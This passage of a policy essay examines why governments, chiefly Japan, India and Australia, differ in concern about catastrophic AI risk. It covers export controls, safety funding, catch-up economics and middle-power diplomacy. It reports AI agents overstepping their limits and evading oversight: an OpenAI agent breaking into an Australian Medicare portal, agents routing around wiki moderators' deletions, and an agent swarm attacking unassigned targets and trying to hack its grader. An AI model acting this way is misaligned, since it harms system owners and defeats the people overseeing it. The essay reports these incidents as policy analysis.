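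Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that exporting them no longer required a licence. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos for its foreign partners. Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

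Working closely with the developers did not protect foreigners. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable, but British customers lost it along with everyone else, and the order also covered foreign engineers at Anthropic. Nationality mattered instead, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos back. Other governments learned from the episode that they depended on decisions made in Washington, whatever they thought about the risks of AI. Seoul soon announced plans for its own cybersecurity model (Park, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, 2026).

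### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, while foreigners were still locked out of Fable on security grounds, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government system. The agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

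Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

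The delay in alerting the Australian government caused as much anger as the breach. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute.

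Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). In November his government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

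The Australian government also plans an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could fine companies that refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report cyber incidents. None of this is law yet, so the government isn't bound by it, but fining American AI companies would risk a dispute with Washington.

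### Whether exposure has replaced proximity

Australia is an obvious problem for the idea that concern spreads outward from the labs. It builds no frontier models, yet its prime minister took the issue to the United Nations. Norway and Finland also have no frontier labs, and both have called for control of advanced AI.

Between August and November, Australia's government learned that a frontier lab's agent had broken into one of its systems, and the government's plans became much more specific. Australia's culture and its proximity to the labs barely changed over that period. A defender of the proximity explanation could reply that Australia is closer than it looks, because it belongs to the Five Eyes, has a safety institute, and has an agreement with Anthropic that covers joint evaluations. But Australia already had all these ties in August. The breach can't account for the whole policy,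 since the government was already moving in this direction, as the title of Grattan's *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (2026) indicates. This is also only one case.

The obvious revision is that concern now depends on exposure and access rather than on proximity. Exposure gives a government a reason to care, and access lets it check what companies say. This also helps explain the timing, because in 2023 few people outside the labs had seen a model do anything alarming, so early concern depended on knowing the builders. By 2026 a minister could learn about the danger from an incident in their own country.

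But exposure is such a broad idea that it can be used to explain anything after the fact. Every country with computers is exposed to Mythos, and every country except the United States was exposed to the June order, so exposure in general can't explain why some governments reacted more than others. A useful explanation needs a definition of exposure set in advance, such as an incident in a public service or the number of essential systems that rely on a foreign model. It also needs to separate the kinds of exposure. Australia suffered an intrusion and planned to regulate AI companies, while South Korea, worried about losing access, planned to build more AI. An Australian advisory even told government agencies that they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. If the pattern holds,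 a breach of a public service in Japan or India should do more to advance safety regulation there than another export control would.

A government can also be exposed to frontier models without knowing what their builders know. Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, 83 days after it happened. In Germany, OpenAI agents used a public wiki as a message board, and when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to get around the deletions. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI, and researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. OpenAI apparently never disclosed the episode. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Australia will need its new law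 to get similar warnings from OpenAI.

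## Missing money and networks from effective altruism

Researchers in Asia may have avoided studying catastrophic risk because almost nobody would pay them to do it. Donors linked to effective altruism paid for much of the early work on the subject, and most of the groups they supported were in the United States and Britain. If this explanation is right, research on catastrophic risk appears where its funders and training programmes are. A young researcher in Seoul or Bangalore who worries about loss of control will probably work on fairness or reliability instead, because those are the jobs available.

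### How a grant becomes advice to a government

A grant-funded salary lets someone study loss of control over AI full time instead of at weekends, and stay in the field long enough to train others. A few such people can start a group that runs seminars and publishes research. Officials can then consult the group when a minister asks whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

Donors have paid for several of these steps in the West. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which advises the foundation Good Ventures. In spring 2025 Good Ventures listed grants for three summer fellowships: $1.7 million for the research group PIBBSS, $350,000 for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and about $245,000 for the University of Chicago. Coefficient Giving also gave $662,378 to the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy.

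Founders Pledge (2026), a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, reports that the American, British and EU bodies responsible for testing frontier models need outside experts to do their basic work. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to increase this capacity. Founders Pledge was asking for donations when it wrote this, but small public bodies that have to test new models every few weeks probably do need help.

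Donors aren't essential for funding researchers, because a government could pay their salaries itself. Donors also can't guarantee that a ministry with no interest in catastrophic risk will consult those researchers.

### Where the grants went

The clearest grant data come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of the $34.33 million the fund recommended that year. The only listed recipient clearly based in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India is the Singapore AI Safety Hub, with $336,000, or about 1 percent of the total. Of that, $36,000 depended on the hub raising matching donations. The Oxford China Policy Lab, a British group, got $719,000, more than twice as much.

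The fund also supports work on other dangers, such as pandemics. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which classified the 89 recommended organisations, put AI's share of the funding at 86 percent. If we count only the AI funding, the Singapore hub's share rises to 1.1 percent.

Open Philanthropy lists another 25 grants, mostly for AI risk and from around the first half of 2025, totaling at least $27.9 million. None went to recipients in the four countries. Together, the two sets of grants come to about $62 million, of which the four countries received about half a percent.

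This estimate is rough because it is based on a small sample of 25 grants. It also leaves out the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals, so it could miss independent researchers in Asia.

Grant records also show where a recipient is registered, which may not be where it spends the money. In September 2025, FAR.AI, an American non-profit that also holds workshops in Singapore, received $28.7 million for three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. If FAR.AI spent 1 percent of that in Singapore, the $287,000 would almost equal the hub's whole grant. But even if the true share for the four countries were five times the estimate, it would still be under 3 percent.

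Distance alone did not stop these donors from funding work abroad. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales — AI Policy Work* records a grant of $110,000 for AI policy work in the EU and Latin America. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 to help an American organisation set up an office in Japan and support local research and development, according to Good Ventures' *Renaissance Philanthropy — Japanese Office* (2025). That money came from a fund for economic growth, not from the AI safety budget.

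Funders' greater familiarity with American policy may explain more. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — Work in India and China* (2015), a note on an early grant, that it had concentrated on American policy partly "because we know the most about it" and hoped to support policy work in other countries eventually. Ten years later, it still sometimes paid for international expertise through American institutions. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* (2025) records $443,732 for a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, a specialist on China.

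Researchers in Asia can get funding for AI policy work outside effective altruism. Carnegie India's *Technology and Society* lists 20 supporters of the New Delhi think tank's technology programme, including Tata Trusts, Nilekani Philanthropies and the Indian branches of Google, Meta and Microsoft. The programme has examined whether India needs a safety institute, so its researchers could evidently work on AI policy without Coefficient Giving. But none of these donors is known for a special interest in human extinction. This fits the idea that research topics follow donors' interests, although the list doesn't show that the donors chose the topics.

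### Volunteers in Tokyo

The most detailed estimates of the missing money and networks are for Japan. They come from Koskinen, who helps to run AI Safety Tokyo and so has a stake in the answer. Koskinen spent about 120 hours researching the finances and grant applications of Japanese safety groups, published the spreadsheet and invited corrections. The table compares Koskinen's figures for these groups with the official ones for Japan's AI safety institute. Some people may belong to more than one group.

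| Organisation | People | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | About 35 researchers | Almost none |
| Independent researchers | About 25 | Almost none |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AI Alignment Network | 6 board members | Almost none |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | About half a full-time salary |
| Other groups | About 25 part-time volunteers | Almost none |
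| Japan's AI safety institute | 31, some with other jobs | ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) |

Koskinen estimates that the groups outside government need another $2.1 million for 2027. With it they could hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff, raising the number of full-time paid jobs from 2.5 to 44, at about $51,000 for each new job. Koskinen puts the cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at $60,000, including taxes and insurance, so the plan would need some cheaper staff or people who start partway through the year.

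Koskinen estimates that an entry-level safety researcher in the United States costs $105,000 to $140,000, roughly twice the average research pay in Japan. The American figure comes from a specialised job market, and good machine learning researchers in Tokyo may cost more than the Japanese average. But the American figure is also for beginners, so the gap between people with similar experience could be larger. Either way, Japan looks cheap, so the lack of grants is harder to explain by cost.

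People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and won only tiny grants for event venues. If 20 of the applications were for salaries or research, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the probability that all 20 would fail is about 1 percent. With a 5 percent chance each, it is 36 percent. Without a success rate for similar applicants in London or Berkeley, these failures can't show that donors treat Japan worse.

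Koskinen's explanations include the 50 to 200 hours it can take to win a Western grant, not knowing about foreign donors, and research plans that are still too vague. Visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people from accepting foreign money at all. Koskinen proposes a Japanese non-profit that would apply to foreign donors and pass the money on. If 20 people each applied to five donors, they would write 100 applications, but a shared fund would reduce that to 25, with one from each person to the fund and five from the fund to the donors.

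In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, by contrast, Coefficient Giving says that it and other funders receive few promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, including policy work in "important but currently neglected countries". *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about Coefficient Giving's hiring, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but depend on very few advisers to find projects.

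These accounts are compatible, because an adviser with too little time will probably favour applicants whose work or former supervisor they already know, and few people in Tokyo have had the chance to become known. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a full review only to applicants who first win a smaller preliminary grant. Coefficient Giving opened its call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, to every country but warned of extra checks on charities outside the United States. Its typical grants were $200,000 to $2 million a year, an awkward size for a group that has never had paid staff.

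People leave the field when they can't get grants. Koskinen personally knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan, did safety research for around six months, found no funding and left. Some had completed competitive training programmes abroad, so a donor had probably paid to train them.

AI Safety Tokyo, which had almost no budget, hosted Technical AI Safety, the community's main conference, in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the conference moved to Oxford, where the company Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted it. Koskinen says it moved because Tokyo had no funded organisations that could keep it, though conferences also move for other reasons, such as being closer to speakers. The Oxford Martin initiative had received $5.4 million from Open Philanthropy, more than twice what Koskinen says all the Japanese groups need.

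### What the Japanese government paid for

Meanwhile, Japan's AI safety institute had plenty of money. It received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion a year later, 23 times as much, according to a draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Koskinen's $2.1 million would be less than 4 percent of the new sum. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, as in Britain. The institute had 31 people in April 2026 and plans to reach 60 soon and 100 by fiscal 2028.

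This money has not yet created a field focused on catastrophic risk, partly because most of it is new. The Cabinet Office itself said the institute had too few people and too little money to build its own evaluation tools or test models, and had therefore produced only guides for companies. If that is right, the institute's output should change as the new money arrives.

But the government also wanted more private investment in AI, the stated aim of the economy ministry's (METI) spending plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). Under the plan, the ministry funds private contractors, through the agency that houses the institute, to help produce guides, testing tools and benchmarks. The proposed benchmarks cover bias, disinformation, data leaks, security and robotics, but have no separate category for loss of control.

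The institute's definition of AI safety has a similar emphasis. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines it in terms of fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The definition also includes physical harm, so it could cover a catastrophe, but a contractor could follow it without studying catastrophic risk.

The institute also has no easy way to pay the volunteers. It runs no grant programme, and Koskinen says its reporting rules make small payments difficult. Many of its leaders also work as executives at large companies, and its director, Akiko Murakami, has a senior post at the insurance group Sompo. The Cabinet Office wants ministries to lend the institute 13 more officials, including five for areas such as health care, finance and robotics, and three for security. They would stay for one or two years, which is hardly long enough to build a research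 career.

Governments can pay for this kind of research directly, as Britain's has. In July 2025, Britain's institute and its Canadian counterpart launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about ¥3 billion for research on keeping AI under human control. That is about a third of the Japanese institute's new budget, so Japan could afford something similar. But Britain had an advantage because donors had already spent years supporting researchers who could apply.

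Japan also shows signs of change. The Cabinet Office's roadmap includes tests of whether AI could help make chemical or biological weapons, listed in the same line as deepfakes and copyright infringement. Under the roadmap, the institute would also assess frontier models for dangerous misuse. If the institute carries out these tests with its own staff, Japan will have started work on catastrophic risk with hardly any effective-altruist money. But it may not find the staff. A ruling-party panel asked the government to let the institute pay more than civil-service salaries, and an engineer who works on evaluations for the government thinks Japan lacks strategy more than money.

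### Whether money or concern came first

Donors may give to places where people already care about catastrophic risk, in which case the distribution of grants would not explain the concern. Concern and grants could also have a common cause, since good English, strong universities and contact with frontier labs make people more likely to hear about the risk and to meet a donor.

In Japan, some concern came before the money. People were meeting to discuss AI safety in 2018, AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023, and the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) followed later that year. In June 2024, Koichi Takahashi (2024) presented ALIGN's goal of making AI safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. According to Koskinen, Japan was still far from that goal two years later.

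Concern about catastrophic AI risk in Japan began without grants, but a lack of them may have kept it a hobby. It is also possible that people heard the argument and weren't interested. Koskinen doesn't think so, and expects that advocates could turn Japanese caution about technology into support for AI safety with less effort than in most Western countries.

Open Philanthropy's early preference for the United States is some evidence that funding did not depend only on how concerned people were about catastrophic risk. If it chose American policy partly because its staff knew that area best, some of the difference in funding had nothing to do with how worried people in Tokyo or Delhi were.

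Better evidence would come from recording, for each city, the dates of the first large grant and the first mentions of catastrophic risk in official documents, along with how the number of people working on it full time and their publications changed over time. If money matters, this activity should increase after the grant, and by more than in similar cities without one. If it was already increasing, the donor was probably responding to existing concern.

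Even if growth follows funding, donors may be good at choosing places that were about to grow anyway. Comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them would help isolate the effect of the money, because the two groups should be otherwise similar. Researchers could also study grantees who suddenly lost funding for unrelated reasons. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended a large effective-altruist fund almost overnight, and researchers could check whether its grantees stayed in the field.

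Safety organisations have arrived in Singapore, some with money from effective-altruist donors. Chinese work on frontier risk grew with other backing, so effective-altruist money can't be a requirement everywhere, though it may still matter where neither the state nor companies will fund the work.

If Koskinen's $2.1 million arrived, Japan would immediately have more safety researchers, but only because the money had paid for hiring them. A better test of the funding explanation is whether professors and officials who receive none of the money also take up catastrophic risk over the next few years. If they do so before any large grant arrives, something else must have prompted them.

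## Catch-up economics and resistance to limits on AI capability

Even a well-funded safety group in Tokyo or Delhi would have to persuade a government that wants its country to build and use more AI. Officials might agree with the group about the danger and still refuse to limit AI development at home. Limits could cost the country a great deal and would hardly make the world safer, because the most capable models come from the United States and China. Economic historians have seen the same catch-up reasoning in countries that industrialised late.

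### How latecomers catch up

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economist Alexander Gerschenkron argued that late industrialisers can grow faster than the pioneers because they can borrow technology that took the pioneers decades to develop. But by the time they start, factories have become too large for ordinary private savings to pay for. In Germany, big investment banks raised the money. In Russia, which was further behind, the state raised it, largely by taxing peasants. The later a country started, the more it relied on some central institution to drive growth.

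Chalmers Johnson applied a similar idea to East Asia in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). He distinguished regulatory states such as the United States, which set the rules of competition and mostly leave the outcome to companies, from developmental states such as post-war Japan, which choose industries and help build them. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden added that latecomers compete by learning. South Korean companies started with borrowed technology and improved it in production, while the government gave them cheap credit and demanded results in return, especially exports.

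Frontier AI resembles the heavy industry in these theories. It needs a huge upfront investment, and the leaders' methods are partly available to others. Japan has responded much as Gerschenkron would have expected. Taiwan News reports that the country has brought together a group of large technology companies to support a state-backed company for sovereign AI, meaning models and infrastructure that a country builds and controls itself.

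If Amsden is right about learning, a limit on capability hurts a latecomer more than a leader, because engineers learn to train large models by training them. A Japanese lab that stopped for a year would lose a year of practice and might lose its best engineers to a company in California. The leader would still have its experience, customers and chips.

Latecomers also have a historical reason to be suspicious of limits on AI capability. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to develop their own industries and then told poorer countries not to do the same. American AI companies likewise developed with very few limits on what they could train.

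Gerschenkron's theory also contains an argument for patience, though. If borrowing technology is cheap, a latecomer can let others pay to develop frontier models and use those models a few months later. An essay in a collection by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a similar approach for India. It proposes that India find bottlenecks in the supply chain, build up industries such as processor packaging and testing, and use them as bargaining power, rather than attempt a "sovereignty moonshot".

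### What restraint costs a country with 2 percent of frontier computing

The catch-up logic is easier to check with numbers, which are invented here. A country has 2 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, two leading countries together have 90 percent, and the rest of the world has 8 percent. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and changes in proportion to the amount of frontier development. A catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, of which the country would bear 3 percent, or $3 trillion.

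The country would lose $5 billion a year if it halved its own frontier development. It would lose $4 billion if the leaders halved theirs, because its companies would wait longer for better foreign models and sell less equipment to the leaders.

If the country acts alone, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. This reduction is worth $10 billion to the world and costs the country $5 billion. But the country's own share of the benefit is only $300 million, so it loses $4.7 billion.

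| Who halves frontier development | Fall in yearly risk (percentage points) | Benefit to the country | Cost to the country | Net result for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country alone | 0.01 | $0.3 billion | $5 billion | −$4.7 billion |
| The two leaders | 0.45 | $13.5 billion | $4 billion | +$9.5 billion |
| Everyone | 0.50 | $15 billion | $9 billion | +$6 billion |

A country catching up in AI does best when the leading countries slow down and it doesn't. But it would also rather have a rule that binds everyone than no rule. Its government can therefore oppose limits at home and support them abroad without contradicting itself.

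The result depends on debatable assumptions. A country that only reproduces last year's models probably adds less than 2 percent of the risk, so restraint there is even less useful. But releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download could add far more. If the leaders' slowdown cost the country more than $13.5 billion in lost equipment sales and delayed access, it should oppose the slowdown too.

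Whether a limit helps or hurts followers also depends on its design. A rule that slows only the leaders gives followers time to catch up. Requiring every company to get a licence before training a model above some threshold might keep followers out permanently, especially if the leaders helped to write the conditions. A country that expects to reach the frontier should therefore support the first kind of rule and oppose the second.

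### Japan's laws and plans

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 has no penalties. According to Haggard and McKinney, it sets national objectives, creates a headquarters led by the prime minister and leaves the details to ministry guidance. The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan that December. Taiwan News summarises the plan's priority as "deploying AI quickly enough to matter rather than constraining its development".

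On 10 July 2026, when Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters approved the draft of a second plan, Prime Minister Takaichi said that advanced AI was directly linked to solving Japan's problems and making the country stronger, but also brought new risks such as misuse in cyberattacks (首相官邸, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). She promised concentrated investment in AI for robotics and other competitive industries, for work where Japan is short of staff, and for strategic fields such as defence.

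Takaichi also promised to strengthen the safety institute and to review the AI Promotion Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She evidently saw no conflict between closer checks on AI and building more of it.

Many Japanese officials probably see slow adoption as the more urgent problem. Only 8.9 percent of the medical, care and welfare sector and 12.4 percent of logistics and transport have adopted generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). An official worried about a nurse shortage will see those figures as a failure to use AI, and a warning about superintelligence won't help fix that failure.

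The government's timetable reflects this. A new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, first met on 22 October. It aims to settle its reform principles and plans for faster adoption by the end of the year, and the government gave companies until 30 October to report regulations that hinder them. The council's agenda includes the review of the AI Promotion Act, but stronger AI governance will take shape only after New Year, according to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (春夏冬, 2026). Johnson's developmental state would choose this order, although a busy government might also just start with the easier items.

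### India's guidelines and summit

India published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The guidelines also rely mainly on existing laws instead of proposing a new one for AI.

Ravindran, who led the drafting, has defended these priorities by pointing to the people who might get health care and schooling through AI. Unlike Takaichi's argument, his is about what Indians would go without, so it applies even if India never builds a leading model. It is also harder for a foreign critic to answer, because a delay that loses a Japanese company some market share might leave people in an Indian village undiagnosed.

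The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 had a similar emphasis. The Star's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2026) reports that the organisers called it the first summit of its kind in the Global South on a technology that wealthy companies in rich countries dominate.

In June, an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. This exposed a weakness in the argument for patience, since a latecomer can use other countries' technology only as long as they allow it. The Indian government began work on domestically controlled AI infrastructure, as Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Public proposals included a fund of $5 billion a year, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

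In *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, said, "We can't have abrupt cut-offs." The American official Jacob Helberg described a gradual release of models to trusted partners. The US government had justified its restrictions on security grounds, so officials in Delhi had fresh evidence that a safety measure in one country could cause a supply problem in another.

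### The September 2026 call to slow down

Three months later, on 12 September, the head of a leading AI company proposed a limit himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

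His plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other labs did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not propose to stop training models, and he thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

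Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposed AI slowdown on the same day, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were opposed or sceptical, according to 전자신문's *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026). Most governments were less supportive. Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reported that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy and that European governments ruled out halting AI.

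Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then, a White House accord had recommended steps similar to his first one. He now proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also postponed training its next flagship model until January, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026).

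In the worked example, a slowdown by the leaders is the best outcome for a follower, but investors in Asia sold on the news. On 14 September, the first trading day after the essay, shares in the Japanese technology investor SoftBank fell 13.2 percent and those of the memory-chip maker Kioxia fell 9.8 percent, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026). Tokyo Electron, which makes equipment for chip factories, fell 3.7 percent. These companies earn money from the race, so a slowdown that helps a Japanese lab catch up could hurt the Japanese firms that invest in the leaders or supply them. India sells much less of this hardware, so it has less to lose from a slowdown.

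Taiwan is a useful comparison because it makes most of the leaders' advanced chips. 謝 (2026) reported in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* that, five days after the essay, Taiwan's government said it would continue its large AI construction programme and its economy ministry stressed that customer demand remained strong. South Korea's AI committee also ruled out slowing its own development.

*「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (親松, 2026), an analysis by the New York bureau chief of the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi, describes the dilemma that a country which slows down for safety loses the race, but concludes that people need to brake now to gain time. By contrast, in October the Japanese and American business councils asked their governments to speed up cooperation on AI, help companies find energy for it and align their rules, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

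Analysts made almost exactly the catch-up argument about India in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026). They said that India was not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern.

Countries trying to catch up also had reasons to distrust Amodei's proposal for coordinated pacing. He wrote that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and in November he still wanted to keep export controls on China. A reader in Seoul or Delhi could see this as a plan to preserve the existing ranking. *그들만의 리그, 제2의 핵우산 전략?* (오, 2026) reported growing suspicion in South Korea that the companies' talk of safety hid another motive. Some Americans had doubts too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

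### Low concern or rejection of one remedy

The catch-up logic explains why a government would refuse to limit AI at home, even if it were very worried about catastrophe. In the worked example, if officials put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 10 percent instead of 1 percent, halving the country's own AI development would be worth $3 billion to it, still less than the $5 billion cost. The chance would have to reach about 17 percent a year before the benefit of acting alone exceeded the cost.

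A government's position on limits for the leaders is better evidence of its concern about catastrophe than its position on limits at home. With the same numbers, a slowdown by the leaders benefits the country whenever the yearly chance of catastrophe is above about 0.3 percent. If the chance is between 0.3 and 17 percent, a self-interested government should therefore reject limits at home and welcome them abroad. A government that opposes both thinks the risk is very small, expects large losses from a slowdown, or doesn't trust the leaders to keep their word.

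The replies to Amodei don't show which of these it was. Taiwan and South Korea were mostly talking about their own development, which his plan would hardly have limited. A government could want OpenAI to slow down and still tell voters that its own programme would go ahead.

Japan's ruling party also looked into the danger without proposing to limit development. On 13 October its AI panel questioned Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about cyberattacks that use AI, and the panel's head, Takuya Hirai, said that recent attackers had very probably used AI (春夏冬, 2026, *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合*). A week later Japan joined a G7 digital ministers' meeting that produced a statement on frontier AI safety.

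The catch-up logic might still reduce concern indirectly. Psychologists have found that people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed solution. In experiments that Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published in 2014, American Republicans were more willing to accept a forecast of global warming when the remedy was a free-market one than when it was regulation. If officials in Tokyo first heard about loss of control from people who wanted to pause AI, they may have dismissed the danger along with the pause. Ministries also commission studies on the problems they are responsible for, so a ministry charged with promoting AI will learn much more about adoption than about catastrophe.

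If so, concern should rise when advocates offer a remedy that doesn't limit capability, such as testing. Testing is also much cheaper. If a $50 million testing programme removed a tenth of the risk from the example country's own models, the country's share of the benefit would be $60 million. That would exceed the programme's cost even without counting the ordinary bugs it found.

Catch-up logic alone doesn't explain timing well. Japan was as far behind the frontier when it moved towards regulation in 2024 as when it retreated a year later. By then the United States had repealed its own order on AI. That sequence fits a version of the argument in which followers accept rules when their competitors do. Taiwan News describes the same problem among Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all hope to become the third power in AI and so keep their rules light. It suggests that common testing methods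 and incident reporting would reassure each government that the others weren't gaining an advantage.

### Safety testing as a help to exports

Safety rules don't always slow a latecomer down. When the United States made its emission limits much stricter in the 1970s, Honda developed an engine that met them without a catalytic converter, and the engine helped it win American customers. In Amsden's account, South Korea made exports a condition of government support, so its companies had to satisfy demanding foreign buyers.

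Haggard and McKinney apply this idea to AI, arguing that a safety proposal undercuts the Japanese and South Korean strategies if it looks like an external constraint, but supports them if it makes the two countries' AI "exportable and trusted". Testing could also help at home, since a Japanese hospital that has avoided generative AI for fear of a wrong diagnosis might start using a system with a good safety record.

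Exporters have a reason to test only for what their customers care about. A hospital in Jakarta will pay more for a Japanese system that makes fewer mistakes and doesn't leak patient records, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is slightly less likely to contribute to a disaster somewhere else. Trade is therefore likely to increase work on reliability and privacy first, and work on catastrophic risk mainly where the customer could be a victim, as in cyberattacks. Exporters probably won't test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or would resist being shut down, unless a government requires it.

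## Middle-power diplomacy as a reason to take up frontier safety

A government that cannot build leading models may still want a say in how others build them. Middle powers can form coalitions, offer expertise and host negotiations, and these activities matter more in safety than in a race for computing power. On this explanation, officials take up the risk of losing control of AI because the subject gives their country influence, and they might do so even if the risk didn't worry them much.

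In "Lilliputians' Dilemmas" (1969), Robert Keohane defined a middle power as a state whose leaders think it can't act effectively alone but may have an effect in a small group or through an international institution. *Relocating Middle Powers* (Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, 1993) added that such states rely on technical skill and diplomatic energy, concentrated on a few issues. A well-known success of middle-power diplomacy is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Canada started the process, Norway hosted the final negotiations, and the treaty came into force without the United States, Russia or China.

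Canada and Norway are also prominent in the AI coalition of 2026. Countries that joined the mine treaty had to destroy their own mines, but most countries have no frontier models to give up. A rule on frontier models would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, so a middle power can ask for one while sacrificing little itself. This fits the catch-up logic, in which a follower gains most when only the leaders slow down.

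### What a middle power could gain

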